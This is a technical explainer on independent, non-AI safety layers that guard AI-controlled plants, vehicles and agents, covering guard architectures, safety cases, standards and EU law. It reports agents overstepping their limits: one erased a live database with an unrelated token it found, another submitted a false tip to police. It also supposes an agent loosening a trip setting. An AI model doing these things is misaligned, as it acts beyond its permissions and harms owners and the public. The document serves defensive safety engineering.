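| A hypervisor on one computer | Interference between programs | The chip, its power supply and the hypervisor | Evidence that the hypervisor works |
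| One-way data link | Commands from the AI component's network | Staff who change settings by hand | Changes require a visit to the equipment |
| Different sensing principles | Weaknesses of one type of sensor | Assumptions about the process | More types of instrument to maintain |
| Passive device | Faults in power, signals and software | The process fluid and the sizing calculation | Works only on some hazards |

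A hypervisor is a small program that divides one computer into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Nesti and colleagues chose one because a second computer can be too big or heavy for a small vehicle, or use too much power. Their design gives the neural network and the safety functions separate processor cores and memory. It also divides the cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and reserves part of the main memory's capacity for each side. Without these measures, a busy neural network could slow the monitor down even if it never touched the monitor's data. The safety side also operates the sensors and motors, so the network cannot bypass it.

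Everything then depends on the hypervisor. It is small, which makes it easier to check than a full operating system, but it cannot protect against a broken chip. This may be acceptable for a vehicle that brakes automatically when the computer stops, but an aircraft whose fallback has to keep it flying needs a second computer.

A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at the trip system and only a receiver at the other end. Operators and the AI component can see the trip system's readings, but no signal can travel back to it. This is stronger than a firewall, which is software that somebody can misconfigure.

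Using sensors that work on different principles helps when they also have different weaknesses. A temperature trip still works when dirt blocks the pipe to the pressure sensor. A camera and a laser range finder are a weaker pair, because thick fog impairs both.

The relief valve needs no power, signal or software, and its spring responds directly to the pressure. It can still fail from the same cause as the AI component, because the same process fluid flows past both its inlet and the sensors. Bridges and colleagues note that relief valves are much less reliable in acid, for example, than in clean gas. If the AI component changes the process so that sticky by-products form, they could block the relief valve and the sensor pipe at the same time.

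### An AI agent that can change the settings

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software. Suppose the company asks an agent to reduce unplanned shutdowns, and the agent's account can edit the configuration of a programmable trip. Raising the limit from 10 bar to 14 bar would reduce shutdowns. The agent could do this without a hostile aim, by misunderstanding its task, editing the wrong file or following an instruction that an intruder had hidden in a document.

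In the earlier example, one overpressure in ten disabled the trip, which limited the risk reduction factor to 10. If the system that causes the overpressures can also change the trip's settings, nobody can say what share of overpressures will come with a disabled trip, so the engineers have no basis for giving the trip any credit.

Passwords are a weak barrier if the agent works on a computer that stores them. A one-way link or a hard-wired trip is safer because it removes the connection. A programmable trip can also have a key switch that blocks every change until a person turns it. These measures slow legitimate changes, but the reactor's limit should rarely need changing.

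The agent can also affect the trip through people. It might draft a maintenance instruction with the wrong pressure, or recommend a bypass that a busy supervisor approves. The company should therefore keep the approved settings in a record the agent cannot edit, and technicians should test the trip against that record.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

When two systems interfere, the easiest solution is often to switch one off. Uber's self-driving division did this with the factory braking system of its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official US report on the crash.

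The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and driving software. Volvo had equipped it with a system that used radar and a camera to detect an imminent collision, warn the driver and then brake. It shut off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies gave investigators two reasons for this. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system's command took priority if both ordered it to brake.

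Uber's software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the earlier track each time. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if that could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

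The only safeguard left was the person in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator's attention also depended on the AI, because people tend to stop watching a system that usually works, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

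Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But even a less effective system would have had a good chance of making the crash less severe.

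The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy. Before testing resumed in December 2018, Uber resolved the technical conflicts between the two systems by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command had priority. Volvo's system then stayed on while Uber's software drove. Volvo's system may have contained some AI, since its camera had to recognise pedestrians, but its value in this case came from having its own sensors and a different developer.

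### A checklist for assessors

| Question | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the layer have its own sensor and its own connection to the process? | Two readings freeze or drift together |
| Can it act without any part that the AI component uses? | The same valve or processor appears in both sets of drawings |
| Does it reach the safe state when power or the network fails? | Test records cover only normal operation |
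| Can anything on the AI component's side change its settings? | A setting differs from the approved record, or the log shows a change from an account the AI can use |
| Do different people maintain the two systems at different times? | Calibration records show the same name, date and gauge |
| Is it on whenever the AI component is in control? | A driving mode disables it, or a bypass has no end date |
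| Did someone check its design assumptions separately? | Both designs cite the same calculation, or nobody has revisited it since the process changed |
| Does the calculation allow for common causes? | Someone has simply multiplied the failure probabilities |

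## When only AI can recognise the danger

The reactor's trip doesn't need AI because a switch can detect the danger by measuring pressure. No instrument measures whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, or whether a prescription will harm the patient. If only a trained network can recognise these dangers, a rule that every protection layer must be free of AI seems to force the owners either to run the AI component unprotected or not to run it.

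Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who distrust AI components, raise this objection themselves in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They want to surround such components with guards, each consisting of a monitor and the action it triggers. In a driverless car, engineers can assure a guard that contains no AI, meaning that they can justify a firm guarantee about what it does. But such a guard detects little more than "something solid ahead" and responds by braking hard. A guard that uses AI to recognise objects may respond earlier and more gently, but nobody can guarantee that it will recognise the danger.

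### Eight ways to guard a driverless car

A driverless car's software has two main jobs, perception and planning. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar into a world model, a constantly updated map of nearby lanes, vehicles and people. Planning uses this model to decide how to steer and brake. Engineers can guard the planning quite well, because a conventional program can simulate each proposed manoeuvre in the world model and reject any that ends in a collision. The world model is the weak point of this check because AI produced it.

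Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. The table keeps their numbers but groups the architectures by what the guard relies on.

| Guard relies on | No. | Arrangement | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1 | AI does both perception and planning | Nothing |
| The AI's own world model | 3 | A conventional guard checks each manoeuvre | The guard's rules, but not the world model they apply to |
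| Other AI perception | 5 | The guard has its own world model, from a different AI perception system | No more than in 3 |
| Other AI perception | 6 | Different AI perception systems produce one world model, which planner and guard share | The whole system, but only weakly |
| Simple non-AI sensing | 2 | A conventional backup guard can override the AI | Protection from the hazards the backup covers |
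| Simple non-AI sensing | 4 | 2 and 3 together | As in 2, with fewer demands on the backup |
| Simple non-AI sensing | 7 | 2 and 6 together | As in 2, with better reason to expect few demands |
| Simple non-AI sensing | 8 | 7 with several backups and a selector | As in 7, with a backup suited to each situation |

In architecture 3, the guard can approve a dangerous manoeuvre even if its rules are excellent. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the world model too, so the guard calculates that the road is clear. This can happen with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for keeping a safe distance, or with REDriver, a program that checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. More rules wouldn't help, and neither would a mathematical proof that the guard applies them correctly.

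The missing item can be something nobody thought of. In the San Francisco accident, the driverless Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Pulling over is usually a sensible fall-back, and it would have been harmless if nobody had been under the car. Bloomfield and Rushby would expect the training data to include other objects under the wheels, such as traffic cones, so a network would have to generalise from cones to people.

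A second AI perception system would probably share such gaps, which is the problem with architectures 5 and 6. Architecture 5's one advantage is that the guard's perception can be simpler than the car's. To predict how others will move, the car has to tell cyclists from pedestrians and even detect where a driver is looking. The guard can treat everything as an unknown object and draw a generous safety box around it. Bloomfield and Rushby think it would be hard to produce credible evidence that this simpler perception is more trustworthy, even though it sounds so. Two world models also tend to differ, and each difference can cause a false alarm.

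Architecture 6 merges the results into a single world model, and merging can also go wrong. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian partly because it prioritised first one type of sensor and then another. Combined perception systems tend to be more reliable than the individual systems, but nobody can say by how much in a particular car, because engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities.

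Perception networks are hard to assure partly because a tiny change to an image can completely change the network's output. *Synergistic Simplex* cites work in which altering a single pixel did this, and small stickers can make a network misread a traffic sign. Methods for proving that a network resists such changes do not yet work on networks as large as a car's object detector, and such a proof would not show that the output is correct.

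Architectures 2, 4, 7 and 8 all have a backup that engineers can assure. The obvious model for this backup is automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In its basic form, a radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short program uses the physics of braking to calculate when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for such a system in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Some current versions use AI perception and lose this advantage.

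However, the automatic braking system may brake when the car was about to change lanes anyway, and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. The main AI also has to avoid some safe manoeuvres because they would set off the brakes. The American Automobile Association found that current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Collisions also aren't the only danger. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

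Bloomfield and Rushby also present the case for the blunt guard. Accidents begin in many ways (one US study used 37 categories), but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard can work without analysing what led up to that point. This argument is persuasive for solid objects in the car's path, but it does not cover the Cruise car after its first stop, when the right response was to stay where it was.

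The objection to a strict rule is therefore weaker than it first seems. A car needs AI to tell that a figure at the kerb is a child about to run, but not to detect that something solid is in front of it. However, the simple guard reacts later. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car doing 10 m/s, a brake that takes 0.4 seconds to act and slows the car at 5 m/s² still leaves it moving at 7.7 m/s on impact. An AI component that recognised the child earlier might already have slowed the car. The non-AI alternative is a limiter that holds the car to 5 m/s on streets where children may step out, so that it could stop in 4.5 metres, but this would slow the car even when no children were there.

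### Making a crude guard tolerable

Some owners can change the application so that a simple guard is enough. A drone that has to stay over empty land does not need to recognise people, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when it nears the boundary. A shuttle bus with its own fenced track can stop for anything on the track, though building the track adds to the cost. Engineers call this narrowing the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The guard must also stop the AI component from taking the system outside those conditions, because the guard's protection depends on them.

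Architectures 4 and 7 leave the car on ordinary streets and add a separate AI safety layer between the main AI and the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an object in the road that the main AI classes as a cardboard box and would drive over. The backup would class it as an obstruction and brake hard at close range. The safety layer, which treats the object as unknown and possibly dangerous, could move the car into another lane well before that.

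The safety claim doesn't rely on the AI safety layer, just as a nuclear power station's safety claim doesn't rely on its limitation system. For example, if the main AI drives towards a real obstacle once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (both figures are illustrative), the car hits something once in a million hours. If the AI layer deals with nine obstacles out of ten, the passengers get one emergency stop in 10,000 hours instead of ten. The engineers can still claim one collision in a million hours, provided the AI layer doesn't create dangers of its own, such as swerving into another vehicle.

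This also makes the AI layer easy to test. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours should have about 100 emergency stops without the layer and about 10 with it, and anyone can count these stops within months. Checking whether the layer prevented accidents would take far longer because accidents are so rare.

Architecture 8 adds several backups, each for one kind of situation. In city traffic, the backup might be radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing, look further ahead and only reduce the speed. Running all the backups at once would cause too many false alarms, so a selector switches between them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the selector will probably need machine learning, which would be an exception to a strict non-AI rule. They hope its task is simple enough for ordinary testing and careful development to suffice. If the selector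 chose the wrong backup on 1 demand in 100, and that backup did nothing, the overall risk reduction factor could not exceed 100, however good the backups were.

In the longer run they hope for perception that starts from the world model, predicts what the sensors should show next and treats a large error as a surprise to investigate, whereas today's systems work from the image to the objects. If a car ahead vanished from view, the software might infer that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, was now hiding it, and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody can yet assure a system of this kind either, so for now it would sit above the backup and reduce how often the backup is needed.

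Car makers have begun to sell combinations of learned and conventional driving software. In January 2026 Nvidia presented its system for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a learned system does the core driving and a conventional safety system runs in parallel to add what Nvidia describes as redundancy and safety guardrails. An assessor would want to know where the conventional system gets its world model. If it comes from the same AI perception that the learned system uses, the arrangement is architecture 3, even if the rest of the safety system's code is conventional.

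### Letting the guard borrow from the AI

A lidar guard that stops for everything solid will also stop for cars parked in the next lane. It could ignore them if it had the lane positions, but cars usually find lanes with machine learning, and safety standards normally bar unverified AI output from safety functions. *Synergistic Simplex* sets out conditions under which the guard may use some of that output.

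The design extends an earlier one, Perception Simplex, whose guard uses a conventional program to group laser points into objects. Its designers worked out from the geometry that the program will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the guard is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high within 30 m. The vehicle in the earlier braking example can stop in that distance from about 14 m/s, even if the AI component accelerates as hard as it can before the brakes act. For an obstacle 30 cm high, the distance shrinks to 10 m and the safe speed to about 7 m/s. The guarantee therefore always comes with a maximum speed and a smallest obstacle.

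Under the new design, the guard may use an AI output only if that output neither feeds into the AI's obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies, but a learned program that cleaned up the lidar data for the AI's obstacle detector would not, because a fault in that program could hide an obstacle from both the AI and the guard. Using the detected lanes, the guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores any others.

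If only the obstacle detection fails, the car is as safe as it was under Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails as well, it is not. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so in an unguarded car, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the guard. When both faults are present, the chance of an accident is

- f₁ under Perception Simplex;
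- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard.

With values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, these come to 10%, 28% and 55%. *Synergistic Simplex* excludes the double fault from both designs' guarantees because a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway, like a car with broken brakes.

That is fair for the proof, but the owners still need to know how often the double fault occurs. In the tests, one network, TransFuser++, detected both lanes and obstacles using the same sensors. Neither output fed into the other, but low sun could make both wrong at once. A diagram of which program feeds which does not rule out this kind of common-cause failure.

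The main tests ran in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle. To imitate a missed obstacle, the experimenters replayed the AI's driving commands from an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded AI hit it every time, and both guards stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no collisions, but the car finished 1 route in 10 under Perception Simplex and 7 in 10 under the new design. In a second simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's location to the planner and let it try a new route before braking. The car then finished 29 of 39 routes.

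Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in four, so the case for the guard rests on the geometric argument rather than the tests. That argument assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away, so the design could plausibly suit a motorway with separate carriageways. It does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road, and *Synergistic Simplex* leaves crossing traffic as an open problem.

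### Fixed rules for language models and agents

Harmful medical advice is even harder for a simple guard to detect, because it has no physical properties, such as height, for a sensor to measure. Conventional code can still check anything expressed as a number, a name or a permission.

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Deleting a database the agent has no right to change | A harmful change the agent does have the right to make |
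| Spending limit | A payment above the limit | A pointless purchase below it |
| Dose range | A tenfold overdose | The wrong drug at a normal dose |
| Plant limits | A valve setting outside the approved range | An unsuitable setting inside it |

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident that permissions could have prevented. In late April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across an access token for the cloud service PocketOS used, and with this token it erased the volume holding the live database. If the token had worked only in the test environment, the deletion would have failed, even if nobody had foreseen what the agent might try.

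A list of forbidden acts is much weaker. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a tip form for the Philadelphia police. The agent submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

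These were only instructions, but software that strictly enforced the same list would also have let the tip through. A ban on all forms would have stopped it, but would also have blocked harmless search boxes. The guard would have to work out what a form was for to tell a search from false evidence in a murder inquiry. The owners could have listed the websites the agent was allowed to use. That is safer, because anything they forgot stays blocked, but it would have defeated the purpose of trying random pages.

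Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply fixed rules to language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. Their framework requires the model to put its advice into a structured record, with the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the authority it is acting under. A conventional program then checks five things:

- The record is complete.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
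- The advice deals with the relevant hazard.
- The action follows procedure and is within the model's authority.
- The predicted consequences stay within the plant's safety limits for a fixed period.

Advice that fails any of the five gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a missing permission. The scoring does not use a second language model as a judge.

The framework separates a correct diagnosis from an acceptable action. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of reactor cooling, yet recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter or comes too late to help. The right action might also be to wait. In one distillation column case, the model lacks the authority to intervene, and the correct answer is to pass the decision to a person. The model's authority can shrink during an emergency, for example because a sensor has become unreliable, but no justification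 in the model's output can extend it.

Misra and colleagues want the checker to trust evidence based on its source, such as a live plant signal, rather than the model's claim that it is reliable. Otherwise the checker would have the same weakness as a driving guard that uses the AI's own world model. The first release covers two plants and reports no results for any language model. It is a test to run before use and does not block commands in a running plant. Its main limit, which any such program would share, is that its rules contain only what engineers wrote into them. If they left out contaminated raw material, advice to keep feeding it to the reactor could pass all five checks.

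Some aspects of sound advice can be checked in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking the same question several times, changing only the patient's race or sex, and comparing the answers, which ordinary code can do. But a model that gives every patient the same bad advice will pass, so a doctor, or another AI system with a measured miss rate, still has to judge whether the advice suits this patient.

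Narrowing the application helps here too, as it does with the shuttle bus. A medical assistant doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its makers can block them. More importantly, they can work out what might go wrong with medical advice, which is hard when people may use a model for anything.

### Whether safety engineering is enough

All these rules depend on people being able to state what the system is, where it operates and what harm it could do. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that this ability breaks down for highly capable AI. Long is a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, so the criticism comes from inside the field. In Long's view, engineers who try to apply their methods to such a system immediately meet unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what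 it means for something to have goals and act on them.

Engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around everything the designer is responsible for and calling the rest the environment. Long explains that a boundary that is too tight leaves some risks out of the safety argument, while one that is too wide makes designers responsible for risks they cannot control. The engineers then state the operational design domain and mostly consider harm from intended use.

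An engineer can define the reactor's boundary in an afternoon using the plant drawings. It is much harder to define the boundary of an agent that can write programs, open accounts and hire people. A script that the agent left running on a rented computer last week might belong inside the boundary or outside it. The operational design domain is also hard to define if the agent can change the conditions it works in. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context of use, but a general-purpose agent may work in dozens of contexts in a day.

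Bloomfield and Rushby reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider it intractable to align opaque AI systems with human goals, so they would treat safety as a systems engineering problem, which they call difficult but more tractable. Restricting what an agent can reach does not require a theory of its goals. In their view, policy should look at the application as well as the AI model, and in high-risk uses should encourage or require external monitoring, separation between parts and fail-safe mechanisms.

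The PocketOS case supports Bloomfield and Rushby, since a narrower token would have been enough. Their answer is less convincing for an agent with broad access. They themselves warn that the boundary of an AI system may be wider than its designers expect, which is close to Long's point. They also set aside superintelligent AI as remote, but they wrote that in October 2025, and AI has advanced too quickly since then for a safety argument to rely on that assumption. For the social harms of AI only somewhat better than today's, they could suggest nothing beyond vigilance by its developers, whether voluntary or regulated.

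Owners who want more work from an agent will usually give it more permissions. Each new permission allows something that a fixed rule used to block, and leaves more to the agent's judgement, which no fixed rule can check.

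## Getting the layer approved and keeping it working

Before the reactor runs under AI control, its owners have to persuade someone outside the project, such as an assessor or regulator, that the trip makes it safe enough. They usually use an assurance case. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs describe how to build one in an article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the product is safe", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence such as a test result. The developer also records every assumption, for example that the users are experienced.

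With the trip in place, most of the claims in the safety case are about a switch, a relay and a valve. If safety depended on the AI component, much of the case would concern its training data and test results. Someone would also have to turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model, which *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) calls a great challenge.

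### A case for the reactor

The top claim is that an overpressure started by the AI component will burst the vessel at most once in 100,000 years. It rests on five smaller claims, whose figures are again illustrative:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Before any AI error can burst the vessel, the pressure at the switch passes 10 bar, and closing the feed stops the reaction in time | A hazard study repeated for the AI component, and laboratory tests of the reaction |
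| Timing | After a trip, the pressure stays below 15 bar, where the relief valve opens | The measured closing time, and a calculation for the fastest possible reaction |
| Reliability | The trip fails on at most 1 demand in 200 | Failure data for the switch, relay and valve, and records of tests |
| Independence | Nothing that makes the AI component fail can also disable the trip or change its limit | Drawings, a site inspection, and a test with the AI component's computer and network switched off |
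| Demand | The AI component starts at most two overpressures a year | Simulation at first, then the operating record |

The timing claim needs a short calculation. Suppose the pressure rises by at most 0.3 bar a second, the trip takes 4 seconds to close the feed, and the raw material already in the vessel adds another 2 bar. The pressure then peaks at 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 2 = 13.2 bar.

If the alarm fails 1 time in 10 and the relief valve 1 time in 100, as before, the vessel bursts 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00001 times a year, which just meets the target. The owners expect only 0.2 overpressures a year, which would reduce the burst rate to a tenth of the target.

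Coverage is probably the weakest of the five claims. Technicians can measure a closing time, but no measurement can show that the hazard study found every way the AI component could cause harm. The case also covers only one hazard. Any other, such as a toxic by-product, would need its own safeguard and set of claims.

### What remains to be shown about the AI component

Only the demand claim depends on how well the AI component performs. By the 3/T rule, the owners need 18 months without an overpressure to show a rate of at most two overpressures a year. If the trip only just achieved the minimum risk reduction factor of 20, they would have to show a rate of at most 0.2 a year, which would take 15 years without an overpressure. Buying a better trip therefore saves the owners more than 13 years of collecting evidence about the AI.

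The owners have no operating record on the first day. They can have the AI component advise the operators for some months first, as ENEOS Materials did, and treat the demand claim as provisional when the AI takes control. To check the claim, Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the assurance case is no longer true. In their example, the developers of a system that detects people would have to investigate if it missed somebody in more than, say, five successive images.

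At the reactor, the indicator could be how many times a year the pressure passes the 8 bar alarm level. If the true rate were two a year, five or more would occur in only about one year in 19. Five in a year would therefore be a good reason to return control to the old controller and look for the cause.

The owners also have to show that the AI component, or something else, keeps the plant within the conditions the engineers designed the trip and the relief valve for.

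### Standards and official guidance

An assessor can judge the trip by established standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, and the IEC (2026) set for process plants still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 with a 2017 amendment. These standards are not laws in themselves, but IET explains that British authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety, which they normally do by following recognised standards. Where no standard fits, companies can argue from first principles.

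The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Part 1 will set out how independent the people who check a safety system must be and include more detailed rules on their competence. For Part 3, on software, IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change).

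The new edition also clarifies which AI it covers. ISO/IEC's TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody has identified such methods. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I, and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III algorithms, although safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs them. If the final text keeps this wording, the standard will not cover a large neural network that nobody can analyse, which is consistent with Ladkin's account of the committee members' views.

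TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, including AI systems guarded by non-AI safety functions. IET expected publication in 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC.

One open question is how strictly to treat AI that reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a maker of industrial sensors, reported in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that some people want light rules for it. Kindermann would still ask its developers for managed requirements and solid proof that the concept works, and also expects that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI for safety, whereas now they have to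 justify using it.

IET gives the most direct advice on a non-AI layer, stating that "in many cases, a deterministic rule-based protective layer will be required" to keep an AI component within safe limits. This is a recommendation, and IET warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

In US aviation, the FAA intends to use existing safety rules for AI wherever they are adequate. These rules already require an aircraft system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA's AI roadmap, which adds no requirements, holds the designer accountable for what an AI component does. It also calls for separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation.

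EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, reports in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that it already applies its non-binding AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are binding requirements written for a particular project. It also reports that high safety standards have pushed some applicants away from machine learning and back towards systems based on explicit knowledge.

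UK nuclear operators have a legal duty to reduce risk whether or not they use AI. NCC Group's advice on how an AI component might satisfy that duty is not a rule.

### The EU's two laws

The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, and its Machinery Regulation can both apply to AI in dangerous equipment. How they apply depends on whether the AI affects safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed how the two laws interact.

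Under the AI Act, a part of a product is a safety component if it is meant to reduce a safety risk or if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI safety component is "high-risk" if the product belongs to a listed category and an outside body must check that the product complies with the law. High-risk AI must meet requirements that include risk management, data quality and human oversight.

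A neural network that replaced the reactor's trip would clearly be a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a nearly identical example of an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The AI controller is harder to classify because its purpose is to improve yield. The July amendment excludes AI used solely for performance or other aspects unrelated to safety, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

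The Commission says that AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component if the appliance is designed so that an AI failure could cause a fire or explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The reactor's owners could argue that their design is different because the trip limits the damage from an AI failure to a lost batch.

The argument is reasonable, but a budget based on it would be wrong if the argument failed, so a cautious company would prepare for the high-risk rules.

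The draft guidelines predate the July amendment, and the European Commission says they are not binding. They also define endangerment as an increase in hazard, and an AI component that causes more overpressures increases the risk even with a trip in place.

Pressure equipment is among the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, from 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission has to identify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. (A separate list of high-risk uses, which does not depend on product law, has an earlier date of 2 December 2027.)

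The July amendment treats machinery differently. The Commission has to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Those requirements must take effect by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer would then, in principle, need only one assessment, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

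For a factory robot, the choice of safeguard affects the approval route. A light curtain, which contains no AI, stops the robot when somebody breaks a beam. A camera system that recognises people with machine learning can do the same job, but as Locherer and colleagues explain, an outside organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, each unit or the manufacturer's whole quality system. Locherer and colleagues mention that there may be too few notified bodies for this work. The regulation also refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it, so people could dispute whether the term covers a network that stays fixed after training.

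| Position in December 2026 | Rules and guidance |
|---|---|
| Required now | Existing aviation safety rules, EASA's special conditions for the projects concerned, the UK nuclear duty to reduce risk |
| Required from a fixed date | Machinery Regulation (20 January 2027), AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in pressure equipment (2 August 2028) |
| Recommended or voluntary | Current editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, IET's advice on a deterministic layer |
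| Drafts and plans | IEC 61508 Edition 3, TS 22440, the Commission's guidelines, the FAA's roadmap |

### Proof tests

Approval is based on the trip's design, but its parts can break before the trip is needed. A proof test finds such failures by triggering the trip. At the reactor, a technician raises the pressure at the switch with a hand pump, notes the pressure at which the switch opens, and checks that the valve closes completely and in time.

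Suppose the trip breaks without anyone noticing at a rate λ of 0.01 a year, or once a century. If technicians test it every T years, the chance that it breaks between two tests is about λT. A breakage is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the trip stays broken for half of it. This is the reasoning behind the formula used earlier:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

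With a yearly test, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. With a test every five years, it is 0.025, or 1 in 40. Just before a test, the probability is twice the average.

Testing more often helps only if the test itself does not leave the reactor unprotected. If each test disables the trip for eight hours while the reactor keeps running, the figures become:

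| Time between tests | Broken unnoticed | Disabled for testing | Total | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0004 | 0.0110 | 0.0114 | 88 |
| 5 months | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0043 | 234 |
| 1 year | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | 0.0059 | 169 |
| 5 years | 0.0250 | 0.0002 | 0.0252 | 40 |

The best interval between tests is √(2τ/λ), where τ is the length of a test in years, which here gives about five months. Owners of a batch reactor can avoid the problem by testing between batches, when the feed is closed anyway.

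A test also has to cover the whole trip. If technicians check the switch and relay but not whether the valve seals, some failures go undetected until the next overhaul. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of failures and an overhaul every ten years finds the rest. The average probability of failure is then 0.9 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.0095, nearly twice the figure for a complete test.

### Bypasses and records

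Technicians sometimes need a bypass to repair or test the trip while the plant runs. If somebody leaves the trip bypassed for three weeks in a year, it is unavailable 5.8% of the time. Its risk reduction factor for that year falls from 200 to about 16, below the minimum of 20.

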